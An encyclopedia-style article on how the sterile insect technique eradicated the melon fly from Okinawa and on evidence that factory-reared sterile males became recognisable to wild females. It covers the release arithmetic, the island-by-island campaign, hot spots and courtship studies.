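# Evolved avoidance of sterile males in the Okinawa melon fly eradication program

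## How releasing sterile males suppresses a population

The melon fly (*Zeugodacus cucurbitae*) is a fruit fly whose larvae feed inside melons, cucumbers and related crops. Between the 1970s and 1993 Okinawa Prefecture, the island chain at the southern end of Japan, eradicated it by releasing tens of billions of factory-reared, sterilised flies. During the campaign, researchers reported that wild females on Okinawa Island had become less willing to mate with the released males. The report is of interest beyond melon growing because the campaign's method, the sterile insect technique (SIT), seems at first sight to leave a pest no way to evolve resistance.

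Older papers call the species *Dacus cucurbitae* or *Bactrocera cucurbitae*. The adult is 6 to 8 millimetres long. The fly is native to India and now lives across southern Asia, in parts of Africa and on a number of Pacific islands. It attacks at least 125 kinds of plant, including squash, bitter melon, tomatoes and beans. A female inserts her eggs two to four millimetres deep into young fruit or soft stems, and may lay as many as 1,000. The larvae eat the fruit from within and usually pupate in the soil. The fly arrived in Hawaii around 1895 and was already a serious pest there by 1897. Growers can wrap each developing fruit, destroy infested crops, or spray poisoned protein bait on the plants where the adults shelter, but these measures mostly protect individual fields and do not eliminate the fly from the district.

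The melon fly develops from egg to adult in 12 to 28 days and can complete eight to ten generations a year. A population can therefore recover quickly from a setback. It can also evolve quickly, since a decade-long campaign can span 80 to 100 generations.

### Sterility by radiation

According to *History of the Sterile Insect Technique* (Klassen and Curtis, 2005), three researchers independently had the idea of using an insect's own males against it in the 1930s and 1940s: A. S. Serebrovskii in Moscow, F. L. Vanderplank at a tsetse fly station in what is now Tanzania, and E. F. Knipling at the US Department of Agriculture. Knipling's version was the one that spread. He targeted the New World screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat the flesh of living cattle, and in 1954 releases of sterile screwworms eliminated the fly from the island of Curaçao in seven weeks. The following year, *Possibilities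 of Insect Control or Eradication* (Knipling, 1955) set out the principle for insects in general and the limitations he saw in it.

Radiation makes the males sterile. In 1927 the geneticist H. J. Muller reported that ionising radiation can cause dominant lethal mutations, which kill the embryo whatever the other parent contributes. Entomologists took this up only in the 1950s, according to Robinson, Knols and colleagues (2009) in *Conceptual framework and rationale*, a paper on using sterile males against malaria mosquitoes. A program breeds the pest in a factory, irradiates it, usually at the pupal stage, and releases the adults. A heavier dose makes it more likely that every sperm carries at least one lethal mutation, but it also damages the rest of the insect, and a damaged male wins fewer mates.

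"Sterile" is a slightly misleading word for these males. As Robinson and colleagues point out, the male has to produce live sperm and deliver it with seminal fluids that make the female behave as a mated female does. She then fertilises her eggs with his sperm and lays them, and the embryos die. If the male had given her no sperm, or the wrong fluids, she might have gone back to looking for a mate instead of wasting her eggs.

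Sutter, Price and Wedell (2021), in *The impact of female mating strategies on the success of insect control technologies*, note that in species whose females mate with several males, a female that has mated with a sterile male may soon mate again. If the next male is fertile, she recovers some of her fertility, and the release is less effective.

### The arithmetic of collapse

Suppose M wild males and S sterile males compete on equal terms for the same females, and each female mates once. The chance that a female's mating is fertile is then the wild share of all the males:

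P = M / (M + S)

*The sterile insect technique is protected from evolution of mate discrimination* (Bull and Gomulkiewicz, 2022) credits this calculation to Knipling's 1955 paper. Let b be the growth factor, the number of daughters per fertile female who survive to breed. With equal numbers of males and females, the next generation contains b × P × M wild males. The population shrinks when bP is less than 1, or equivalently when S exceeds (b − 1) × M. Suppressing a pest that can multiply fivefold therefore takes more than four sterile males for each wild one.

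In a population with 1 million wild males, releasing 9 million sterile males makes only one male in ten wild, so one female in ten breeds successfully. If the population would grow fivefold per generation when left alone, the next generation has 500,000 wild males instead of 5 million. Releasing another 9 million sterile males then gives 18 for each wild male, twice the previous ratio. The table continues this example with the same release in every generation, and its last column shows the same population under an insecticide that kills 90 percent of the flies in each generation.

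| Generation | Wild males | Sterile males per wild male | Chance of a fertile mating (P) | Wild males under the insecticide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 9 | 0.10 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 | 18 | 0.053 | 500,000 |
| 2 | about 131,600 | 68 | 0.014 | 250,000 |
| 3 | about 9,500 | 950 | 0.0011 | 125,000 |
| 4 | about 50 | 180,000 | 0.000006 | 62,500 |

Both methods halve the population in the first generation. The insecticide keeps halving it and takes about 20 generations to bring it below one male, assuming no fly becomes resistant. The sterile males do this in the fifth generation. They work faster only because the program releases the same number of them each generation, however few wild males remain. If it released fewer as the wild population fell, keeping the ratio at nine to one, the population would only halve each generation, as it does under the insecticide.

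If too few sterile males are released, the wild population grows. With 3 million sterile males instead of 9 million, a quarter of the females breed successfully, and fivefold reproduction raises the wild population from 1 million to 1.25 million. This lowers the ratio of sterile to wild males, which keeps falling until crowding stops the growth. A program that starts just below the threshold can release flies for years with little effect.

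Real releases are also less effective than the formula predicts, for reasons that all bring them closer to that threshold. The first is mating competitiveness, which is how often a sterile male wins a mating compared with a wild male when both are equally available. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) says SIT is effective only if the sterile males compete successfully for wild females. If the sterile males in the example were half as competitive as wild ones, the 9 million would have the same effect as 4.5 million fully competitive ones. About 304,000 wild males would remain after four generations, instead of the 50 in the table, and the population would die out in the eighth. The population would not decline at all if competitiveness were below about 44 percent.

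Crowding can also weaken the effect of sterile males. Robinson and colleagues describe a population in which half the larvae die from overcrowding. Halving the number of eggs that hatch then makes no difference to the number of adults, because the larvae that do hatch have enough room to survive. Sterile males also have little effect on a female who mated before flying in from elsewhere, because she arrives carrying fertile sperm. For these reasons, programs tend to reduce the pest population by other means before the releases begin, and an island is a good place to use the method.

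### Why the method looked hard to evade

Insects become resistant to insecticides so regularly that entomologists plan for it. A fly that can break down the poison, or that dislikes the taste of the bait, benefits greatly and may have little disadvantage otherwise. Resistance to sterile males looks harder to evolve, for several reasons.

The released males belong to the pest's own species, and a female must mate to reproduce. If she became less responsive to males generally, she would lose fertile matings along with sterile ones. She benefits only if she can tell the two kinds apart, which may be impossible when the sterile males are bred from the same stock as the wild population. Bull and Gomulkiewicz suggest this as one possible reason why resistance is so seldom reported, but they doubt that it holds everywhere, because mass rearing may change how males court.

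The table also shows suppression accelerating. A pest that survives the first rounds of sterile releases faces a much higher risk from the next one and has less time to evolve resistance, whereas the risk from spraying stays roughly the same from round to round. Bull and Gomulkiewicz build their main argument on this point and extend it to females that prefer wild males. Robinson and colleagues note more simply that sterile insects work best at low pest densities, because the released males seek out the remaining females, which no spray does.

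Resistance to the sterility itself would also be hard to evolve. Radiation breaks chromosomes in many different ways, most irradiated sperm carry more than one lethal mutation, and no two males carry the same set. A gene that rescued embryos from one of these mutations would not protect them from the others. Robinson and colleagues call it "inconceivable" that wild females could become resistant to the lethal effects. That seems right, but it covers only the mutations, and they go on to ask whether females could become resistant to the males that carry them.

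The record of SIT programs has also encouraged confidence on that question. Bull and Gomulkiewicz state that reports of females evolving to discriminate are rare, citing a 2005 chapter by Whitten and Mahon, and Sutter and colleagues also judge such cases to be "quite rare". However, that rarity would be weak evidence if nobody was looking for such cases.

Bull and Gomulkiewicz concede that discrimination is difficult to detect in a program that is also failing for other reasons. They give more weight to the programs that succeeded, because resistance in those programs did not evolve fast enough to save the pest.

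### Behavioural resistance

Some entomologists had doubts early on. Richardson, writing about the screwworm program in 1979, suggested that pests might evolve resistance to SIT, as they do to other control methods. *Targeting male mosquito mating behaviour for malaria control* quotes Huettel's more general point that "the male sterile technique is an exercise in post-mating reproductive isolation". Post-mating isolation occurs when two populations can mate with each other but leave no viable young. In nature, this favours individuals that avoid the fruitless matings, and it can help to split one species into two. On this view, a long series of releases sets up the early stages of the same process, with the factory flies as one population and the wild flies as the other.

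Huettel's argument points to behavioural resistance, a heritable change in the wild population's behaviour that makes a control method less effective. The most direct form of resistance to sterile males is discrimination, a female's tendency to mate with wild males rather than sterile ones. A heritable increase in how often females mate would also be a form of resistance. Sutter and colleagues describe one of the few experiments on behavioural resistance, in which populations evolved in the presence of sterilised males. Afterwards, females neither mated more often nor discriminated against sterile males. The result is weak evidence against the evolution of resistance, because the starting populations may have lacked the genetic variation in mating frequency that selection needs.

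Genes that block the sterility itself act in the embryo and do not affect the female's choice of mate. They are very unlikely to arise against radiation, which causes many random mutations. Newer methods instead use a single engineered lethal gene, identical in every released male, and Robinson and colleagues expect that a natural variant able to disable it would spread very rapidly. *Wolbachia pipientis Associated With Tephritid Fruit Fly Pests* makes the same distinction for males made incompatible by the bacterium *Wolbachia*. The wild population might acquire a bacterial strain that restores fertility, or its females might evolve to avoid the males or their sperm. Of these, only avoiding the males would be a change in mating behaviour.

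Behavioural resistance is easy to confuse with a decline in the factory flies. Males bred for many generations in a factory may become worse at courting, and wild females will then mate with them less often even if the females have not changed. Bull and Gomulkiewicz show that the two problems are equivalent in the formula because both make each sterile male count for less. A fall in the sterile males' mating success therefore cannot establish behavioural resistance unless different females are also compared using the same males. A program can replace a poor factory strain with fresh wild stock, but this would not remove an evolved preference from the wild population.

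Robinson and colleagues set three conditions for such resistance to evolve. Mating with a sterile male must reduce the female's reproductive success, sterile males must have some trait by which she can recognise them, and her ability to recognise it must be heritable. They put this reduction at 100 percent, so every program meets the first condition. The second depends on how the species mates. They expect more risk where females choose among males than where males seize any female that comes near. Females choose in species that form leks (gatherings of males that display to visiting females), and the melon fly is one of these species.

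## The Okinawa campaign and its results

The melon fly had only recently reached most of the Japanese islands where the campaign took place. *わが国において根絶に成功したミバエ類の根絶防除事業の概要*, an overview by an agriculture ministry official, Yoshizawa, dates the first Japanese record to 1919, in the Yaeyama group, which includes Ishigaki and lies closest to Taiwan. The fly had reached the Miyako group by 1929 and then spread no further for 40 years. It appeared on Kume Island in June 1970 and on Okinawa Island, the largest in the prefecture, in September 1972. By August 1974 it had spread to all of the Amami Islands to the north, which belong to Kagoshima Prefecture.

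Besides damaging crops, the melon fly restricted trade. Because of it, Japanese law barred growers on these islands from shipping host fruit and vegetables to the mainland, except for a few kinds that they could fumigate first. Reducing the number of flies would not have lifted the ban, so the government aimed for eradication. It began with an experimental project on Kume in 1972, the year Okinawa returned from American to Japanese administration. The US Department of Agriculture had already eradicated the melon fly with sterile males on Rota, in the Mariana Islands, in 1963.

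### Killing wild males first

On Kume and each of the three large island groups, staff began by killing wild males, before releasing any sterile flies. They soaked fibre blocks, rope or string in an insecticide and cue-lure, a chemical that strongly attracts male melon flies. On Miyako, helicopters dropped 40 five-centimetre pieces of string per hectare every month. *Eradication of the Melon Fly, Bactrocera cucurbitae Coquillett, by Mass Release* (Kakinohana, Kuba and colleagues, 1997) reports that this cut the number of wild males to less than a twentieth of what it had been in the same season before treatment.

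The lure treatment made the later releases much more effective. After 95 percent of the wild males have died, a release that would have given one sterile male for every two wild males gives ten for every wild male. Sasaki, Kaneda and Oikawa (2022), in *Suppression of cue-lure attraction in male Bactrocera cucurbitae (Coquillett)*, point out that the lure also attracts sterile males, so using both methods at once wastes many of the released flies. On northern Okinawa Island, staff stopped the lure treatment when the releases began.

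Japanese planners had already worried that another pest, the oriental fruit fly, might evade a lure. They eradicated it from Okinawa by 1986 using a male attractant different from the melon fly's and no sterile flies. On the Ogasawara Islands, however, an earlier American attempt had reportedly failed. Yoshizawa writes that planners feared a strain that responded poorly to the attractant. They therefore added sterile releases there.

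### The trials on Kudaka and Kume

The first sterile flies were released on Kudaka, a small island that had about 10,000 wild melon flies in October 1974. Iwahashi made nine weekly releases there starting in mid-November, each about ten times the estimated wild population, and reported the results in *Suppression of the Melon Fly, Dacus cucurbitae COQUILLETT* (1976). The ratio of sterile to wild males peaked at 8.23. The share of eggs that hatched fell from 55.6 percent on 11 December to 7.0 percent on 14 January, while in a comparison area on Okinawa Island it ranged from 45.8 to 86.7 percent.

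These figures allow a check on how well the sterile males competed for mates. If they competed equally with wild males at the peak ratio, about 11 percent of matings would be fertile. Multiplying that by the hatch rates in the comparison area gives an expected hatch of 5 to 9 percent, and the observed 7.0 percent falls in that range. Iwahashi likewise concluded that field conditions had not greatly reduced the males' ability to compete. The check is approximate because the ratio changed from week to week, but it is a useful baseline, since these wild females had no history of exposure to sterile males. The trial's timing was also lucky. Rats and mice ate an estimated 85 percent of the pupae in the fourth release, and Iwahashi attributed the good ratio mainly to the seasonal decline of the wild flies.

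Kume was harder because it covers 60 square kilometres and had about 2.5 million mature wild males in the peak season, while the factory could produce only 1 to 1.5 million flies a week. After two years of lure treatment and poisoned protein bait, staff began releasing about 1 million flies a week in February 1975 by placing pupae in buckets around the island. The ratio of sterile to wild flies in the traps did not rise above one. At that ratio, half of all matings are fertile, so a population that can more than double each generation can still grow.

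Based on the estimated wild population, rapid eradication was expected to take 4 million sterile flies a week. Staff raised the releases to 2 million a week in September 1975, and by May 1976 the trap ratio had reached ten. They then released 3.5 to 4 million a week, and the ratio passed 100. Kakinohana and colleagues report that infested fruit disappeared in August 1976, while Kakinohana (1993), in *沖縄県におけるウリミバエ根絶防除事業*, gives October. No infested fruit appeared for a year, or about eight generations, and the government lifted the shipping restrictions in September 1978. The project had used about 360 million sterile flies.

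Before the final increase, Kume's wild flies had lived with sterile males for about 15 months, roughly ten generations, without dying out. Selection for avoidance could have been strong during this time. If a female was twice as likely to accept a wild male as a sterile one when she met both equally often, she would leave a third more offspring than a female with no preference at a ratio of one sterile male to each wild male. At a ratio of ten, she would leave over four-fifths more. Once the ratio passed 100, the population had only a few months left to evolve.

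### The reinvasions of Kume

*Invasion of Kume Is. by the Melon Fly, Dacus cucurbitae COQUILLETT* (Koyama and Tanaka, 1984) reports that melon flies reappeared on Kume four times by 1982, in autumn and winter. Staff were still releasing about 6 million sterile pupae a month on Kume and about the same number on the islets between Kume and Okinawa Island. They then released about 20 million more a month on Kume, and the flies were gone by the following spring.

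Koyama and Tanaka concluded that the flies had come from the islets, where the wild population seemed to become dense every summer. They also blamed the poor condition of the released pupae, which left too few effective sterile adults on Kume to stop the incoming flies from breeding. In the summer of 1982, staff increased releases on the islets by about 15 million a month and improved the release method on Kume. No melon fly appeared on Kume that year.

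Selection could also act on the islets without the population collapsing, since wild flies remained numerous there alongside the sterile ones. But the islets lay close to Okinawa Island, where the large-scale releases had not yet begun. Any flies arriving from there would have brought in genes from a population under no such selection and slowed the evolution of a preference for wild males on the islets.

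### Weak releases and hot spots on Miyako

The plan for the rest of the prefecture depended on a new factory in Naha. Kakinohana writes that Okinawa Island and its neighbours would need at least 100 million sterile flies a week, about 25 times as many as Kume, and that nobody on the project had worked on that scale. The staff therefore started with the Miyako group, the smallest of the three island groups, while still expanding the factory. Miyako had an estimated 34.4 million wild males at the July peak.

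In August 1984 program staff began releasing 30 million sterile flies a week. Most were adults, which staff chilled until they were inactive and then scattered from helicopters. For the first seven months few sterile flies appeared in the traps, partly because of the season and partly because the flies were in poor condition. Only 70-odd percent emerged from their pupae, and 40 to 60 percent survived until release. Kakinohana and colleagues suspected that machines were damaging the pupae by sifting them out of their bedding too early. Staff moved the sifting from the third day after pupation to the fifth or sixth, and redesigned the boxes so that new adults could spread their wings and feed more easily.

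The releases improved, but wild flies remained common in the vegetable-growing areas. To locate them, staff set traps baited with cue-lure and insecticide. They counted the males in each trap and looked for hot spots, where the ratio of sterile to wild males stayed low. From October 1985 they released an extra 6 million flies a week in the Shimoji district, and from February 1986 another 6 million in Ueno and part of Hirara, where new hot spots had appeared. In May 1986 they extended the extra releases over a wider area.

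Kakinohana and colleagues describe how the trap ratios changed as the work progressed:

| Stage on Miyako | Sterile flies per wild fly, traps overall | Sterile flies per wild fly, lowest traps |
|---|---|---|
| Even releases of poor-quality flies | Below 10 | Below 1 |
| Even releases of better flies | 10 to 100 | 1 to 10 |
| Extra releases in hot spots | 100 to 1,000 | 10 to 100 |
| Final stage | Above 100 | Above 100 |

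In the second stage, the overall sterile-to-wild ratio was between 10 and 100, which looks high enough to eliminate the flies. Where the local ratio was only between 1 and 10, however, the flies could replace their losses and spread to other districts. Between 0.1 and 10 percent of sampled fruit remained infested until April 1986, some 20 months after the releases began. Infestation then fell quickly and reached zero after November, and the traps caught no wild flies from February 1987. Before that final decline, Miyako's wild flies had been exposed to sterile males for about 13 generations.

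Trap ratios are also of limited use for detecting resistance, because they measure how many males of each kind come to a lure but not which males the females accept. If wild females began to reject sterile males, the trap ratio could remain as favorable as before while more of the matings were fertile. Staff would see only that wild flies were persisting at a ratio that should have eliminated them, and they would see the same thing if the factory flies had declined in quality.

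### Okinawa Island, one area at a time

The Okinawa group had an estimated 110 million wild flies at the seasonal peak. Work started there in May 1986, before the work on Miyako was finished, and the factory could not yet supply enough sterile flies for the whole group. Staff therefore began in the south of Okinawa Island, where wild flies were densest. Lure treatment reduced the number of males there by about 95%, and in November 1986 staff began releasing 87 million sterile flies a week.

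They then expanded the releases northwards. They added 20 million flies a week in March 1987, and in January 1988 they began releasing 40 million more on the Okinawa Islands and 6 million on the outlying Daito Islands. By April 1988 the release area covered all of the north, and in July they added another 7 million a week. Yoshizawa gives the highest rate for the whole group as 185 million a week.

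Because of this schedule, flies in the south met sterile males up to 17 months earlier than some flies in the north. Flies moving south during that time would have diluted any preference evolving there. The southern population still had a long exposure. Yoshizawa reports no wild flies on Okinawa Island from July 1989, 32 months after the first large releases, or about 21 generations at eight a year. Researchers reported a change in the wild females on this island.

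Hot spots appeared here too. Kakinohana writes that staff had expected them in the south, and that five months after the releases began they started extra ground releases in the districts growing bitter gourd, adding aerial releases from March 1988. Another hot spot formed around an oil storage base in the centre of the island. Aircraft could not release flies over the base, so wild flies bred there and spread into the surroundings until staff released sterile flies from the ground.

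In *Characteristics of Hot Spots of Melon Fly, Bactrocera (Dacus) cucurbitae COQUILLETT*, Nakamori, Shiga and Kinjo (1993) looked for an ecological explanation for hot spots, which they defined as areas where the ratio of sterile to wild flies hardly rises despite frequent and intensive releases. They divided southern Okinawa Island into four zones according to trap catches and the supply of host fruit over the year. The hot spots were all in the zone where wild and cultivated host fruit was available all year and catches exceeded one fly per trap per day in every season. In the other zones, both fruit and flies were scarce for part or all of the year.

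Host fruit is enough to explain why hot spots formed, so a hot spot alone is not evidence that females had evolved to avoid sterile males. However, such avoidance would be most likely to evolve in hot spots, because the flies there bred fast enough to survive while sterile males took a substantial share of the matings. Females that avoided those males would have had an advantage for many generations.

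### Eradication

Kakinohana and colleagues report that traps and fruit surveys found no wild melon flies anywhere in the Okinawa group from December 1989. The Yaeyama group came last, with releases beginning in January 1990 on Ishigaki and neighbouring Taketomi, at 44 million flies a week, and in November on its other islands, at 43 million. The sources disagree on some dates, as the table shows.

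| Island group | Area (km²) | Releases began | Sterile flies released | No further wild flies or infested fruit | Eradication announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kume | 60 | February 1975 | 0.36 billion | August or October 1976 | September 1978 |
| Miyako | 227 | August 1984 | 6.34 billion | February 1987 | November 1987 |
| Okinawa | 1,379 | November 1986 | 30.94 billion | December 1989 | October or November 1990 |
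| Yaeyama | 585 | January 1990 | 15.44 billion | September 1991 or July 1992 | October 1993 |

Over 22 years the prefecture's campaign used about 53 billion sterile flies and cost 17 billion yen, not counting wages. A parallel campaign on the Amami Islands brought the national total to more than 62 billion flies. The evidence for eradication is strong. Wild flies disappeared from the traps, which attract males, and larvae disappeared from the sampled fruit. The fruit sampling would have revealed breeding females even if the males had stopped responding to the lure.

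### Preventive releases since 1993

The melon fly still lives in Taiwan and elsewhere in Asia, so flies can return on the wind or in smuggled fruit. In 1993 Kakinohana argued for continuing the releases in the places most exposed to reinvasion. The prefecture still releases sterile flies in southern and central Okinawa Island and in the Miyako and Yaeyama groups. The latest figures, from Sasaki and colleagues, are 64 million sterile flies a week from May to September and 46 million a week from October to April. This comes to about 2.8 billion a year.

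After eradication, traps detected wild melon flies three times and fruit surveys detected them once. The prefecture runs 534 traps, and the national plant protection office runs another 30 at ports and airports. In fiscal 2019 the traps caught about 361,000 sterile flies, and staff had to distinguish every one from possible wild flies. Preventive releases give resistance little opportunity to evolve because there is no resident wild population. The few wild flies that arrive are vastly outnumbered by sterile ones and have to breed successfully right away.

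### The campaign against *Zeugodacus tau*

A related species, *Zeugodacus tau*, has since become established. The Japanese authorities call it *Bactrocera tau*. It also attacks gourds and melons and responds to cue-lure. Traps on Ishigaki had caught it in 1998 and 2003. In March 2024 it appeared in northern Okinawa Island, and by May surveys had found infested fruit. Releasing sterile melon flies offers no protection against it, because sterile males suppress only their own species. Okinawa's plant pest control centre estimates in *セグロウリミバエ Bactrocera tau（Walker） 防除ハンドブック* (2026) that *Z. tau* completes about 11 generations a year in Naha.

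The prefecture has followed much the same sequence as before. It began putting out boards soaked in lure and insecticide in February 2025 and releasing sterile *Z. tau* in June. By October the fly had reached 26 municipalities in Okinawa, according to the Japanese agriculture ministry's summary of an expert meeting, *第３回「セグロウリミバエ対策検討会議」の概要* (2025). The experts thought the boards were having some effect but could not tell how much. Traps in the Amami Islands had also caught sterile flies from Okinawa, which suggested that wild ones could make the same crossing. At a further meeting in December, the experts thought the sterile releases could be an effective way to eradicate the fly but called for data on how well they were working, according to the ministry's summary, *第５回「セグロウリミバエ対策検討会議」の概要* (2025).

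The releases have not stopped the fly's spread. Kagoshima Prefecture (2026), in *セグロウリミバエの調査結果*, counted 1,299 males in its traps in the Amami Islands between March 2025 and mid-February 2026, and had found infested fruit in seven municipalities. Okinawa Prefecture (2026) lists 35 municipalities, and by 21 August 2026 infested fruit had turned up in all of them except Miyakojima. The list is cumulative from March 2024, so it cannot show whether the fly has since disappeared from any municipality. The national government has extended its emergency restrictions on moving host fruit to 31 March 2027.

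Okinawa's traps caught 3,044 flies in the two weekly counts of 29 June and 6 July 2026, but only 551 in those of 10 and 17 August. The prefecture does not give a cause. Sterile males may have contributed, but so may summer heat, a shortage of fruit or the other control measures. According to the control centre's handbook, infested fruit is common in home gardens and abandoned fields, while netted commercial greenhouses have had none. Unmanaged host plants give the wild flies places to breed, as in the melon fly's hot spots, and the prefecture is asking residents to stop growing gourds and melons at home.

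## How factory rearing made the sterile males recognisable

A wild female cannot directly detect that a released male is sterile, because the lethal mutations are in his sperm. However, she can notice whether, when and where he courts, how his wings sound and what he smells of. Generations of factory breeding changed several of these traits, and radiation contributed much less to these changes.

### Courtship at dusk

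Kuba and Koyama (1985), in *Mating Behavior of Wild Melon Flies, Dacus cucurbitae COQUILLETT*, watched wild flies on a coral tree inside a field cage. As the light faded, males settled on the undersides of the leaves and formed a lek. Each male defended one leaf against other males. After sitting still for a time, he vibrated his wings and released a sex pheromone, a scent that attracts females. A female then approached a male from the front, and he tried to mate with her. According to Shelly and Villalobos (1995), in *Cue Lure and the Mating Behavior of Male Melon Flies*, the pheromone comes from a gland in the male's rectum, and his beating wings help to spread it while making a high-pitched buzz.

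Iwahashi and Majima (1986), in *Lek Formation and Male-Male Competition in the Melon Fly, Dacus cucurbitae COQUILLETT*, observed wild males on weeds along the edges of cucurbit fields. The males mated once for every 61 encounters with females, which suggested to Iwahashi and Majima that the females were choosing their mates. Some of those females may have already mated and had no interest in any male, so the figure probably overstates how choosy unmated females are.

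Iwahashi's 1991 project used video to find out how a female accepts or refuses a male. If she raised her wings and pointed them forward, rubbed herself with her legs, pushed out her ovipositor or turned away, the male kept vibrating his wings and did not mount. He tried to mount once she had folded her wings, faced him, stretched her middle legs sideways and brought her front legs together. A courting male therefore succeeds or fails while he is vibrating his wings.

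Males do not always wait in leks. In a 1990–1991 project, Ito, Yamagishi and colleagues found that Hawaiian males flew about looking for females and courted them where they sat. The researchers attributed this to population density, because Okinawan males did the same where flies were scarce. Results from Hawaii may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour in a dense lek on Okinawa Island.

### What the factory selected for

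Miyatake (2011), in *累代飼育昆虫の虫質管理*, an article on quality control in captive insects, attributes the changes in the Okinawan factory strain to selection. The flies best suited to the factory left the most offspring there, whether or not they would have done well outside. Inbreeding is unlikely to have made the strain deteriorate, because Miyatake reports that staff founded it with 19,281 larvae from many different fields and then kept millions of flies at a time.

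Some of this selection was deliberate. To speed up production, staff collected eggs only from very young females and bred from the individuals that developed fastest. To study the side effects, researchers bred separate lines for early or late reproduction and for fast or slow development, over ten or more generations. Females in the early-breeding line laid more eggs when young and died sooner. The early-breeding and fast-developing lines both started mating earlier in the day, although nobody had selected for mating time. The fast-developing line started five hours earlier than the slow one.

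The reason seems to be that development and mating time share a body clock. Without outside time cues, the clock had a cycle of about 22 hours in the fast-developing flies and more than 30 hours in the slow-developing ones. Crosses between the lines suggested that one major gene affects both the clock and the speed of development. In *Period Gene of Bactrocera cucurbitae*, Matsumoto, Ohta and colleagues (2008) examined the most obvious candidate, the *period* gene, and found that its protein was identical in two strains with different mating times. Later work found a difference in another clock gene, *cryptochrome*.

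Cage life probably favoured early mating as well. Miyatake points out that the cages had no predators to select against flies that mated at the wrong time, and that crowding would have favoured males that forced matings early. The factory flies eventually started mating 40 minutes before wild ones. Miyatake considers this lucky, because melon fly populations become measurably isolated from each other when their average starting times differ by more than 60 minutes. A campaign that pushed slightly harder for fast production might have bred males that started mating too early for wild females.

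The flies adapted quickly to the factory. According to a 2001 ministry review, the Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries Research Council's *野菜の害虫 IV 双翅目 ウリミバエ*, females at first laid well only with undiluted pumpkin juice, but after about ten generations they laid equally well with half-strength juice. Early maturity, high egg production and short lifespan had become fixed in the strain by about the 24th generation.

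Factory rearing also changed the males' song. Kanmiya, Tanaka and colleagues (1987), in *Time-Domain Analysis of the Male Courtship Songs*, measured the gaps between bursts of wing sound in wild, mass-reared and irradiated males. Most gaps lasted 0.15 to 0.30 seconds in wild songs and 0.10 to 0.25 seconds in factory songs. Kanmiya and colleagues suspected that females use the gap as a cue, because it varied less than the other measured features. The two ranges overlap considerably, so a female could not classify every male by the gap alone, but she might still respond less, on average, to factory songs.

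### Radiation and handling

Irradiated males had the same shortened gaps as other factory males in Kanmiya and colleagues' recordings, so rearing, not radiation, caused that change. Radiation does separate damage that depends on the dose. According to the Research Council, 300 gray significantly reduced the males' mating competitiveness, whereas 70 gray sterilised them with little effect on it. Irradiation still damaged the lining of the gut, so the flies absorbed less food and died earlier. Experimenters detected the shorter lifespan in large cages but not in small ones. Irradiated flies also flew for less time and covered less distance as the dose rose.

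Rough handling could do similar harm. Sifting the pupae too early made the flight muscles waste away, a condition known as droopy wing. Early sifting was the suspected problem on Miyako.

Few females ever meet a sterile male that dies early or cannot fly to a lek, so they have little opportunity to discriminate against him. The staff could make up for such losses by handling the flies better or releasing more of them. An unfamiliar song or a failure to court is more dangerous in the long run, because selection can favor females that avoid males with these defects. The two kinds of problem overlap, since a weakened male may also court badly.

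### Wild and factory flies in cages

The Research Council puts the sterile males' mating competitiveness in the field at about 0.8 after five to ten generations of factory rearing and about 0.2 after 18. Males from generations 36 and 37 did no worse than those from generations 17 and 18, so most of the decline seems to have happened early. A change in the wild females could explain part of the decline.

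*Comparison of Mating Ability and Mating Competitiveness between Mass-reared and Wild Strains* (Soemori, Tsukaguchi and Nakamori, 1980) helps to explain why indoor tests failed to detect the decline. It compared wild flies with a strain that had spent 33 to 41 generations in the factory on Ishigaki. In cages of 30 by 30 by 45 centimetres, single pairs of factory flies mated more often than single pairs of wild flies. When the flies had a choice of mates, matings between two factory flies were the most common and matings between two wild flies were infrequent. Adding slices of pumpkin made the wild flies readier to mate.

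Soemori and colleagues then used cages 180 centimetres on each side, with over 140 times the volume of the small cages, or put fewer flies in each cage. Wild males now competed better and factory males worse. The small cages had favoured factory males because the factory had bred flies that mate readily in small spaces. Soemori and colleagues concluded that small cages cannot accurately measure how sterile males will perform in the field.

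The same problem affects a result from Hawaii, where Shelly and Villalobos put three sterile and three wild males with three wild females in 30-centimetre cages. The sterile males took 75 of the 87 matings, or 86 percent. In another part of the study, they had to use only factory flies because wild males seldom called in small containers. The mating result may therefore reflect how badly wild males cope with confinement more than what wild females prefer.

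Timing is a more reliable difference. Kuba and Koyama (1982), in *Mating Behavior of the Melon Fly, Dacus cucurbitae COQUILLETT*, compared a wild strain with an old and a new laboratory strain. Males of the new laboratory strain started vibrating their wings and mating earlier in the day than wild males. Kuba and Koyama then raised one generation of both strains on squash. The offspring kept their parents' timing, which indicates that the difference was genetic and not a temporary effect of factory food. Laboratory females also responded to the male pheromone on their own strain's schedule.

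Whether factory flies mate early depends on which wild flies they are compared with. Matsuyama and Kuba (2009), in *Mating time and call frequency of males between mass-reared and wild strains*, compared Okinawan factory flies, reared for about 150 generations, with wild flies from Taiwan and found that the factory males mated later. Miyatake notes that Taiwanese flies mate unusually early and resemble the fast-developing line at the relevant site in *cryptochrome*. Matsuyama and Kuba also found that the factory males called significantly less often and won fewer matings when females had a choice. They urged the program to improve the strain or bring in a new one.

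The same researchers, Matsuyama and Kuba, had reached a more reassuring result five years earlier. In *Can the Okinawa mass-reared strain of the melon fly, Bactrocera cucurbitae* (2004), they put the Okinawan factory strain and Taiwanese wild flies together in acrylic cages and found no tendency for either to mate with its own kind. Both results can be right, because a test for assortative mating measures whether flies pair with their own strain. If females of both strains prefer wild males, the factory males mate less often even though the strains are not isolated from each other.

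### Mating with and without courtship

The most direct evidence that wild females could recognise factory males comes from Iwahashi's *Influence of the mass rearing on the mating behavior*, a project at the University of the Ryukyus from 1986 to 1988. The project found that mass-reared males competed less successfully than wild males with other males in the lek. It also identified two kinds of mating. In the courtship type, the male meets a female, vibrates his wings for some time and then tries to mount. In the other type, he tries to mount immediately, without vibrating his wings.

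Mass-reared males mated with wild females only when they mounted at once, and failed when they courted. Iwahashi inferred that wild females rejected them because of their wing vibration, which fits the altered song and the refusals later seen on video. The Research Council more cautiously reports that females refused courting factory males more often than courting wild ones. Females had a usable cue in either case, but it would be much stronger if courting factory males always failed.

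If Iwahashi was right, wild females were already rejecting the factory males that courted them, and the sterile releases depended on matings without courtship. Avoidance could then evolve without any new ability to recognise sterile males, because a female that refused every male who skipped courtship would avoid nearly all of them, though she would also lose some matings with wild males. The Research Council reports that females become more willing to accept non-courting males as they age, so a heritable delay in that change could have a similar effect.

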